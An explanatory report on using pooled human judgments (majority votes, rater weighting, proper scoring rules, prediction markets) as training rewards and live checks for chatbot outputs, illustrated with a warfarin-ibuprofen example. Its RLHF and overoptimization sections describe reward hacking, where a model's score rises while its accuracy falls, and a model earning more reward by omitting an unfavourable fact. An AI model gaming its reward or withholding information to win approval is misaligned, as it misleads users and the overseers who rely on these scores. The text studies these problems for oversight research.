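# Aggregated human judgment as a live oversight signal for AI model outputs

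## What a live oversight signal is and how models are judged now

Developers shape a language model's behavior partly by judging the text it writes. A live oversight signal is a judgment of a model's output that arrives soon enough to train the model, or to flag or stop the output. These judgments now come mostly from one person at a time, or from a second program that predicts people's ratings. Economists and computer scientists have devised several ways to pool many people's judgments, including votes, betting markets, and payment rules that score each person's report against other people's. Whether any of these methods could oversee a language model better than single raters depends partly on what the signal is used for.

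### Reward and check

During training, the signal serves as a reward. The model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody is waiting to read the answer, so a score that takes a day may still be useful. The difficulty is getting enough scores. One training run for a legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) used about 15,000.

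Once the public is using the model, the signal serves as a check that can hold an answer back, attach a warning, or send the answer to a person for review. Seconds matter because the reader may act on the answer immediately. Developers already run automatic checks of this kind. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists real-time classifier guards among the protections against the model helping with chemical and biological weapons. An audit, meaning a slow and careful human review of a sampled output, comes too late to help the person who received that output, but it can show whether faster judgments were right.

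Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot what to do about a sore knee. The answer is clear and kind, and gives sound advice on rest, ice and when to see a doctor. But it also recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin. Ten people rate the answer, and the eight who don't know about the interaction approve it. If their verdict is used as a training reward, the model learns to write more answers like this one. A live check based on the same verdict would let the answer through to the patient, who may take ibuprofen that evening.

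### From comparisons to a reward

The dominant method for turning human judgment into a training reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, people rank alternative answers to the same prompt. If several people ranked the same answers, the developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Next, the developer fits a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings and can score any answer, including answers no person has read. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until it tends to write answers the reward model scores highly.

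The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. If the ten raters compare the ibuprofen answer with a plainer one that warns against the drug, the eight who see no error prefer the smoother text, and the two who see it prefer the warning. The dangerous answer gets 80% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points. The two informed raters have narrowed the lead, but the data don't record that they had a reason.

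Often, fewer than ten people rate a pair. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that the standard pipeline treats people as interchangeable, so one judgment per pair is supposed to be enough. If that one rater were drawn at random from the ten, the only judgment would favor the ibuprofen four times in five. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it still depends on the same judgments.

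### What developers disclose

Leading AI companies still use human feedback to build models. Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its system card. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among its reinforcement learning material and states that chats may be used for training when users press the thumbs buttons or otherwise agree. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a similar mixture. The company may train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs. It also has experienced professionals create examples of real work and generates data with its earlier models.

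Neither training summary gives the number of people who judge an answer or the rule for settling their disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis which found that major developers virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of a current model's reward comes from people, or how many people contributed to a given score. Researchers have learned about the quality of the ratings mostly from public datasets and small experiments.

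### Raters who disagree, and faults they miss

RLHF has three well-documented weaknesses: raters disagree with each other, they cannot detect some faults, and training optimizes the model against the reward model past the point where higher scores mean better outputs.

Standard RLHF fits a single score to everyone's pooled judgments (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026). This in effect treats disagreement as noise around a true answer. That is reasonable in the ibuprofen example, where the raters who approve are mistaken. But a rater who wanted a shorter reply isn't mistaken, and averaging obscures that preference. Other ratings may not reflect a settled view at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point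 scale. The experiment doesn't establish which set of verdicts was more accurate, but it shows how much the choice of raters can affect the results.

Wu tested the firmness of individual choices more directly. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then justified their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the text they had turned down. The page showed one answer with no label, so poor memory for unfamiliar prose may explain part of this. Another result is harder to explain away. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

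Labels are most likely to be unstable on close calls, where instability also does the most damage. Wu trained reward models after deliberately reversing some of the comparisons. When 30% were reversed, the signal nearly vanished if the reversals fell on close calls but stayed largely intact if they fell on clear ones. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the usual accuracy measure by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few developers would investigate.

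Fluent writing can also hide errors from experts. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians let two-thirds of the faulty drafts through. Only one physician dealt with all four, and 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy. The study is small, and the participants were editing messages in a simulated routine, which is a different task from looking for errors. Still, at least 13 of the 20 missed each error, so a majority vote would have passed all four faulty drafts. That vote would have discarded much of the knowledge needed to catch the errors, since on average about a third of the physicians caught each one.

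Laypeople also have trouble recognizing inaccurate answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants could not tell AI medical answers from doctors' answers, and on average they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. *But it sounded confident* found strong skepticism toward inaccurate advice in some scenarios and notable agreement with it in others. A confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy. Anthropic's tests found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for longer answers among the common errors in preference data. Adding raters helps less when they all tend to miss the same errors.

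Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model on tasks that its overseers cannot reliably judge unaided. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) compares it to a sale in which the seller knows more about the goods than the buyer. In the paper's example, a forecaster puts the chance of some event at 10%. The model could report a striking fact that would raise the estimate to 40%, and a further fact that would bring it back down to 20%. If the reward depends on how valuable the forecaster thinks the message is after reading it, the model gets a higher reward by leaving out the further fact. The knee answer has the same problem, because ibuprofen does ease pain and a rater who never hears about the bleeding has no reason to mark the answer down.

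### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model that agrees with people most of the time can still mislead when training optimizes strongly for its reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, with true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the better two 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that the worst answer has a lot of. The three rewards come to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

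This reward looks sound on the model's ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Training then maximizes the reward, so the model learns to give the rare bad answer, which scores highest.

Researchers call it overoptimization when a higher proxy score, here the reward model's, lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold score first rose with the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, measured by how far its probabilities had shifted, and then fell. In the legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward*, the effect appeared early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward climbed from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. By the end of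 training, the model scored 43 percentage points below the untrained one on a set of 320 questions, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

A reward model can base its scores on quite trivial features. One in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). So cleaner labels at the start would not be enough. There is a case for having people judge the model's current outputs, since they may notice a habit of apologizing that a reward model trained on last month's answers still scores highly.

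### Getting reports and combining them

Pooling judgment requires elicitation, which is getting each person to report what they believe, and aggregation, which is combining the reports into one verdict or probability. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have worked hard on aggregation but have neglected to ask whether the reports contain real judgments.

Careless reports are the simplest failure. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that annotation relies on an honor code or on cumbersome expert checks. In one of their models, a rater gives a considered judgment with some probability and otherwise answers at random. If considered judgments favor the better answer 80% of the time, and the rater pays attention half the time, the share of recorded judgments favoring that answer drops to 65%. Liu and colleagues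 propose a bonus for raters who do well on golden questions, which are test items hidden among the ordinary ones. These items should have nearly certain answers and look like the others. The bonus rewards attention, but it helps less with the knee answer, because an attentive rater can pass every test item and still know nothing about warfarin.

Raters can be honest and still be wrong, like the eight who approve of the ibuprofen. If pay depends on siding with the majority, one of the two who know better might approve of it too. The pool would then lose what economists call a private signal, which is something one rater has noticed about an output and others may not have. A good payment rule can make it worthwhile for the informed rater to speak up. It may also give the other eight a reason to look the drug up, but it can't supply knowledge they have no way of finding.

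How to pay depends on whether the correct answer ever becomes known. A rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather and paid for accordingly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that scoring rules can price information when the truth becomes known, but that the price has to come from human buyers or evaluators when it does not. The ibuprofen error falls between these cases. A pharmacist could confirm it in minutes, so an audit can supply the answer, but no company could have pharmacists read every chat. Whether the reply was gentle enough for a worried patient will remain a matter of opinion.

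Coyne describes different roles that raters can play. Raters who provide evidence about a fact need relevant knowledge, and there is a reasonable argument for letting the majority decide. When they provide evidence about a community's standards, the split in the vote is itself the finding. Raters may also act as a representative group with some authority to decide how a model should behave, which makes fairness the main concern, or they may simply apply the developer's wishes to new cases. A method of combining judgments that suits answers about drug safety could therefore easily be wrong for judging tone.

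### Five tests

A mechanism for pooling judgment must pass five tests to improve on the single rater and the reward model. The first is honest reporting. A rater who has spotted the ibuprofen should gain by reporting it, even when they expect to be outvoted. Accuracy is a separate test, because the mechanism must still combine ten honest reports into a verdict against an answer that eight of the ten raters liked.

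Once built, the reward model scores an answer without waiting for anyone, and it can score thousands more for little extra money. A pool of people can't match that speed and cost on every output, but their judgment could still be worth paying for on a sample of training answers, or on the few answers after deployment where a mistake would do serious harm.

The last test is whether the signal resists distortion. Somebody with a stake in the verdict, such as a painkiller manufacturer, might bribe raters or vote from a hundred accounts. Training can also distort the verdict, because it rewards the model for whatever wins raters over, and making a paragraph about ibuprofen more persuasive may work as well as making it correct.

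## When many raters beat one, and when they share the same error

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the oldest mathematical argument for trusting a majority over a single judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. Condorcet assumed that voters are competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being right, and that it is above one half. He also assumed that they are independent, so knowing that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%.

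The accuracy of a majority vote rises quickly as raters are added. If raters are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and about 98% in a group of 101. In the largest group, about 61 raters are right on average. That number typically varies by about five, so it seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

By the same arithmetic, when raters are usually wrong, adding more from the same population makes the majority verdict less accurate. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 raters is right only about 2% of the time, and the developer would do much better to ask one person. Two people in ten recognize the danger in the ibuprofen answer, so a single rater gives the right verdict 20% of the time, a majority vote of three 10%, and a majority vote of 11 about 1%.

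### Errors with a common cause

Voting in private doesn't make raters independent in the way the theorem requires, because they still see the same evidence, share habits of thought and work under similar conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these common causes usually make votes right or wrong together. For example, all ten raters read the same confident paragraph about the sore knee, and most of them know ibuprofen as an over-the-counter drug.

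Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For votes, the calculation is short. Suppose n raters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance of the share of correct votes is

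p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With independent raters, r is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose vote share would vary equally:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.1, 100 raters count as about 9 independent ones. The effective number approaches 1/r as the crowd grows, so at this correlation it never exceeds 10. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that even a thousand members count as only about 10. Language models can share errors too, and the nine model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about two independent votes.

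The effective number measures how steady the vote share is, not how often the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* also proves that a growing crowd's error rate approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose raters are right 65% of the time on nine answers in ten, and 20% of the time on the tenth, which contains a hidden drug interaction. Each rater is then right about 60% of the time overall, and r is only about 0.08. A majority of 101 raters would be right about 90% of the time, because it would get nearly all the ordinary answers right. But it would miss nearly all the drug interactions, whereas a single rater would catch a fifth of them.

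The theorem assumes that raters are competent and that their errors are independent, and sorting the answers by type doesn't satisfy both assumptions at once. Among answers with hidden interactions, the raters' remaining errors may well be independent, but the raters are no longer competent, whereas across all answers they are competent but their errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two assumptions. It rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible and prefers the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

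*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* shows that a suitable quorum, or threshold number of votes, can correct a group whose majority always errs in one kind of situation. Suppose each rater objects to 20% of dangerous answers and 5% of sound ones. If 101 people rate each answer and 12 objections are enough to hold it back, the rule stops about 99% of the dangerous answers and fewer than 1% of the sound ones. These results require raters to err independently within each type of answer, and the developer must know both objection rates beforehand. The Bayesian truth serum, which also asks raters to predict the vote, is one attempt to identify a correct minority view without knowing those rates.

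### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Majority voting counts careful and careless raters equally. With an answer key, a developer could measure each rater's accuracy and weight their votes accordingly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate that accuracy without a key. Dawid and Skene developed the method for patient records, which contain errors even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

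The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a model in which each item has a true label that nobody observes and each rater has a table of error rates. For chatbot answers, the table would give the rater's probabilities of objecting to a faulty answer and to a sound one. The model assumes that raters err independently given the true label.

The calculation usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally true and grading every rater against these verdicts. It then estimates how likely each answer is to be faulty, giving more weight to raters with better grades. It regrades the raters against these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the grades and probabilities stabilize. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which writes out both steps for model annotators, recommends the method when annotators have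 different error patterns.

If a rater is right with the same probability a on sound and faulty answers, their vote has weight log(a / (1 − a)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their approval counts against the answer. Suppose half of all answers are faulty, and a rater who is right 90% of the time objects to an answer that three raters who are right 60% of the time approve. The probability that the answer is faulty is then 73%.

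*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that votes from three informative raters can be enough to work out two error rates per rater and the share of faulty answers. Three people who each approve or object can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies must add up to one. That leaves seven independent numbers from which to find the seven unknowns. However, switching "sound" and "faulty" throughout would fit the votes equally well, so somebody has to settle which is which in advance, normally by assuming that raters do better than chance.

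Dawid and Skene's method, which weights raters by their estimated error rates, can be much more accurate than majority voting when raters differ in quality. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, majority voting was right 81.2% of the time, while Dawid and Skene's method was right 88.2% of the time. Replacing the two adversaries with mediocre annotators narrowed the gap to about three percentage points.

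If the method is given a batch of answers like the one about the knee, each with an interaction that only the same two of the ten raters recognize, the majority approves them all. Measured against those verdicts, the other eight raters look excellent and the two appear to reject good answers. The next round gives the two less weight, which makes the original verdicts look more certain. The votes alone can't show whether the two are experts or just unreliable raters.

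The raters' other answers may reveal the difference. If the two have been right 90% of the time elsewhere and the eight 60%, the two objections outweigh the eight approvals. If the eight have been right 70% of the time, the approvals outweigh the objections. A guarantee that *Snorkel* (2017) cites for this kind of model requires average accuracy above one half, a condition that hidden interactions break.

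Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare several imperfect diagnostic tests. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates of their accuracy, but treating one imperfect test as the truth was worse. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that models that allow for dependent errors reduce the bias but are difficult to implement.

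A developer can also supply some trusted labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labeled videos, keeps the labels of a trusted subset fixed and uses each annotator's record on that subset as the starting point for their error table. Audits could provide trusted labels for chatbot answers in the same way, but only if the audited sample includes the kind of error that the crowd misses.

### Lay crowds against experts

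*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared expert labels on five language tasks with labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The workers gave ten labels per item, 21,690 in all, which cost about $26. In one task, they rated the emotions in 100 headlines. On average, the combined ratings of four workers agreed with a panel of experts as well as another expert's ratings did. Two workers were enough for anger, but when rating fear, even ten agreed with the panel slightly less well than an expert did.

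The majority vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time about whether one sentence follows from another, while studies of experts had found agreement of 91% and 96%. The workers also chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. Their majority disagreed with the official label in one passage, where they voted nine to one for a different meaning, and the label turned out to be wrong.

Most of this work requires only ordinary English, but Snow and colleagues found that some workers were much better at it than others. They therefore fitted error tables like Dawid and Skene's on expert-labeled examples and used them to weight the votes. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task.

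News articles are a harder test, because their writers may be trying to mislead. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople's ratings with professionals' on 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for fact-checking. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 laypeople each rated 20 articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence. Half of the laypeople also saw the publisher's name. The professionals' accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other on average. When laypeople saw the publisher, the average rating of eight of them, balanced by political party, correlated at 0.58 with the professionals' average, which is close enough to 0.62 that the difference could be chance. With 22 laypeople, the correlation reached 0.66. The comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because an average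 of three professionals' ratings is less noisy than one professional's rating.

A crowd of 26 people who could see each article's publisher rated a randomly chosen true article above an untrue one 86% of the time. This figure was at least 90% for articles on which the three professionals agreed and no more than 78% for those on which they didn't. Ratings from ten people cost about $0.90 per article. Choosing people with more political knowledge, or a more reflective style of thinking, didn't significantly improve the ratings from a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to agree with the professionals as closely as the professionals agreed with each other.

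Godel and colleagues were less encouraged by their own experiment, described in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021). About 90 Americans and a group of professionals judged each of 135 popular new articles from low-quality sources within 72 hours of publication. A single professional matched the other professionals' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds using simple voting rules matched it less than 63% of the time, or less than 64% when limited to people with high political knowledge. The best machine-learning combinations of crowd ratings reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional on the same articles.

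The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Allen and colleagues included articles from mainstream sources, and many of their articles were months or years old, so the facts had often been established. Their raters judged headlines, while Godel and colleagues' raters received full articles. A live check on a chatbot would resemble Godel and colleagues' less favorable experiment in one important way, because raters would judge new text that nobody has checked. It would also have to finish far sooner than 72 hours.

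The form of the question and the method of combining answers also matter. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), the mean of workers' truthfulness ratings agreed better with experts at the fact-checking site PolitiFact than their majority vote did. A mean preserves the difference between slight and strong doubt. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had football fans bet over $20,000 during a season against point spreads, which are handicaps on the stronger team. The researchers set the spreads too high, and fans picked the favorites too often, even when they knew the spreads were too high. The bias grew over the season. It disappeared when fans estimated the difference in points instead of picking a side, so some shared errors come from how the question is asked.

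### When raters want different things

The jury theorem applies only when one option is correct, and many preference labels don't meet that condition. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual votes in two datasets for training reward models. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in the first and 24% in the second, not counting disagreements that involved only ties and slight preferences. Agreement between raters was 0.268 and 0.389 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

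Zhang and colleagues read two samples of disputed pairs and found that answer length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. These figures probably understate the importance of errors, since a mistake that every rater misses causes no disagreement. Reward models trained on majority labels scored the winning answer higher by about the same margin on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and training on every individual vote didn't fix this. Predicting a range of rewards for each answer made disputed pairs easier to identify.

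*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreements that come from inattention or unclear instructions, and recording those that come from people's beliefs and experiences. In the *Hidden Consensus* study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer, so picking one winner would treat other acceptable answers as failures. For example, if a prompt asks when Malaysia became independent, a rater could reasonably accept 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

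Raters sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when their original preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. Adding raters can average out the effects of passing moods, but as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, some labels don't reflect any underlying preference that pooling could recover.

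### Choosing raters for the task

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares the reliability of single experts and single crowd workers, measured by the correlation between one rater's scores and another's. For relevance, the two were about equal, at 0.45 for experts and 0.48 for the crowd. For consistency, which usually means whether a text sticks to the facts in its source, experts scored 0.90 and the crowd 0.50. By the standard formula for averaging ratings, the average of about nine crowd workers would be as reliable as one expert on consistency. But reliability here only means agreement, so it can be high even when raters share an error, as with the eight who all like the ibuprofen answer.

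Crowds are best at judgments that require only common knowledge and on which people make different mistakes, such as whether a reply is clear, answers the question or sounds angry. Their votes can also show how opinion divides on matters of taste, if the developer keeps the full distribution. Judging drug interactions, points of law or gaps in a technical argument requires someone who knows the subject or has time to look it up. Even then, one hurried expert may not be enough, as the physicians editing AI-drafted replies showed.

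## How scoring rules and prediction markets reward honest estimates

A rater who knows that combining warfarin and ibuprofen is risky gains nothing by objecting if the other raters will outvote the objection. Paying raters for accurate probabilities can change that, if someone eventually establishes whether the answer was sound. The payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, which pays raters the most on average when they state their true beliefs.

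Many payment rules that look reasonable fail this test. Suppose a company pays a rater $1 for every percentage point the rater assigned to the outcome that occurs, and the rater thinks an answer is 80% likely to be faulty. Reporting 80% earns $80 if the answer is faulty and $20 if it is sound, or $68 on average. Reporting 100% earns $80 on average, so the rater does better by exaggerating.

### The logarithmic rule

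Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lists several rules that remove this temptation. The logarithmic rule pays a + b ln(r), where r is the probability the person gave to the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are fixed amounts. If a rater believes that an answer is faulty with probability p but reports r, their expected pay is

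a + b × [p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

As r increases, expected pay changes at the rate b × [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)]. This is positive when r is below p, zero when r equals p, and negative when r is above p, so the honest report has the highest expected pay. With a and b both set at $100, the rater who believes the probability is 80% expects $50.0 from reporting 80%, $30.7 from 50%, $36.0 from 95% and $7.1 from 99%. Reporting 99% has such low expected pay because the rater would owe about $361 if the answer turned out to be sound.

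The quadratic rule is also proper. It penalizes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this penalty the Brier score and use it to compare forecasters. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### What the promise of honesty assumes

Under these rules, honest reporting is the best strategy only for people who want to maximize their average payment, whom economists call risk-neutral. In the example, an 80% report earns $77.7 if the answer is faulty and loses $60.9 if it is sound, while a 50% report earns $30.7 either way. A cautious rater may therefore report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe.

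A dollar must also be worth the same to the rater whatever the outcome. People who would lose money elsewhere if an event happened may bet on it as insurance. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) suggests that institutions with large bond holdings may buy options that pay out if interest rates stay high. Such purchases would raise the probability implied by the price even if nobody thought high rates were more likely.

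Finally, bettors must trust the resolution, which is the event or verdict that decides how a bet pays out. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Markets* that current markets need an outcome that outsiders can verify on a known date. Elections have one, but the question of which language model is better at a task does not. If a human verdict settles the bet, a rater who expects a careless audit has reason to forecast the verdict they expect from it, even if they think that verdict is wrong.

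### Turning the rule into a market

Scoring ten raters separately leaves the company with ten probabilities to combine and ten people to pay. Hanson's market scoring rule instead keeps one public probability that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the logarithmic payment for the new figure and covers the payment due on the old one. Moving the probability of "yes" from p to p′ therefore earns

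b ln(p′/p) if the answer is yes, and b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is no.

Traders can't alter the old figure, so with a single move they still do best by setting the new one to their true belief.

The same rule can run as a market in shares. Each "yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes, each "no" share pays $1 if it is no, and a program called an automated market maker always offers to sell both. If it has sold q_yes and q_no shares, its cost function is

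C = b ln(e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b)).

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase increases C. The price of a "yes" share is the rate at which C rises with q_yes:

p = e^(q_yes/b) / (e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b)).

Rearranging the two formulas gives C = q_no − b ln(1 − p). Someone who buys "yes" shares and moves the price from p to p′ therefore pays b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)), the same amount they would lose under the scoring rule if the answer is no.

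In an example with b = 100 and amounts in dollars, "yes" means that the chatbot's answer is faulty, and the price starts at 0.5. To move it to 0.8, a trader buys 138.6 shares for $91.6, or about 66 cents each. If the answer is faulty, the shares pay $138.6 and the trader gains $47.0. If it is sound, the trader loses the $91.6. A trader who believes the answer is 80% likely to be faulty expects to gain 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or about $19.3. The same trader would expect to gain $16.7 by stopping at 0.7, or $14.8 by going on to 0.9.

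The sponsor can lose only a limited amount, because each trader covers the payment due to the one before. If a second trader moves the price from 0.8 to 0.95 and the answer is faulty, that trader gains $17.2, and the sponsor's total cost is 100 × ln(0.95/0.5), or $64.2. The price can't rise above 1, so the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.3, however many people trade. The same limit applies if the answer isn't faulty. For any b, the maximum loss on a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5 is b ln 2. If the price starts at 0.1 and b is still 100, a faulty answer could cost the sponsor $230, although the average cost would be at most $32.5 if one answer in ten really is faulty.

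The subsidy also solves a problem with ordinary betting, which needs someone on the other side. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) notes that theory predicts no trade among rational people with a common prior, meaning that they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what each has since learned. Each would take an offer to bet as a sign that the other knows something. With a subsidized market maker, an informed person can expect to profit without finding an opponent.

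A larger b gives raters more incentive but exposes the sponsor to larger losses. With b at $1, the sponsor risks 69 cents per answer, or about $10,400 for the roughly 15,000 scores in the legal-reasoning run described earlier. But the rater who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 would expect to earn only 19 cents, which may not pay for the time needed to look up a drug interaction.

### Why an informed trader may wait

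The argument for honesty applies to each trade on its own. Traders who can choose when to trade, or trade more than once, may earn more by withholding their information at first.

Suppose an answer is dangerous if the patient's tablets are a blood thinner and the remedy it recommends contains ibuprofen, and safe otherwise. A nurse can identify the tablets, and a chemist can identify the remedy. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the price starts at 0.25. The nurse finds that the tablets are a blood thinner and now believes the answer is 50% likely to be dangerous. With b = 100, the nurse can expect to gain $14.40 by moving the price to 0.5. The chemist can then infer from the new price what the nurse knows, check the remedy for ibuprofen, and gain $69.30 by moving the price to 0 or 1.

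If the nurse waits for the chemist to trade first, half the time the chemist will find that the remedy is harmless and move the price to 0. The other half of the time, the chemist will raise it to 0.5 and the nurse will then raise it to 1, gaining $69.3. Waiting therefore earns the nurse $34.7 on average, more than twice as much as trading at once. The chemist has the same reason to wait, so the price could still be at 0.25 when the patient reads the answer.

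Traders who hold the same piece of information have the opposite incentive, to trade early, because whoever trades first takes the profit. A developer could restore the incentive to report honestly by giving each rater one turn in a fixed order, but later raters would have to wait for earlier ones.

### Markets against scored polls

Scoring rules can reward accurate forecasts without betting. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of a tournament. Traders competed on earnings, while poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

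Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probability for systematic error, the team polls were more accurate than the markets. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20%. About twenty resolved questions were enough to make a person's record useful. Accurate forecasters tended to revise their estimates often and in small steps. People who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than more modest participants. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison between polls and markets excluded the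 tournament's "superforecasters", who ranked in the top 2%, so they don't account for the polls' advantage. Atanasov cautions that markets with thousands of traders and large sums at stake might have done better.

### Betting or weighting

The polls and markets in that experiment differed both in how people expressed their beliefs and in how the researchers combined them. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) separated these two differences by collecting bets and stated beliefs from the same people. In the third year of the same tournament, 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions and had to state a probability before placing each order. They competed on a leaderboard and received a fixed-value gift card for taking part, so neither their stated probabilities nor their trades earned them money directly.

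The researchers then combined the stated beliefs in increasingly complex ways. Their version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

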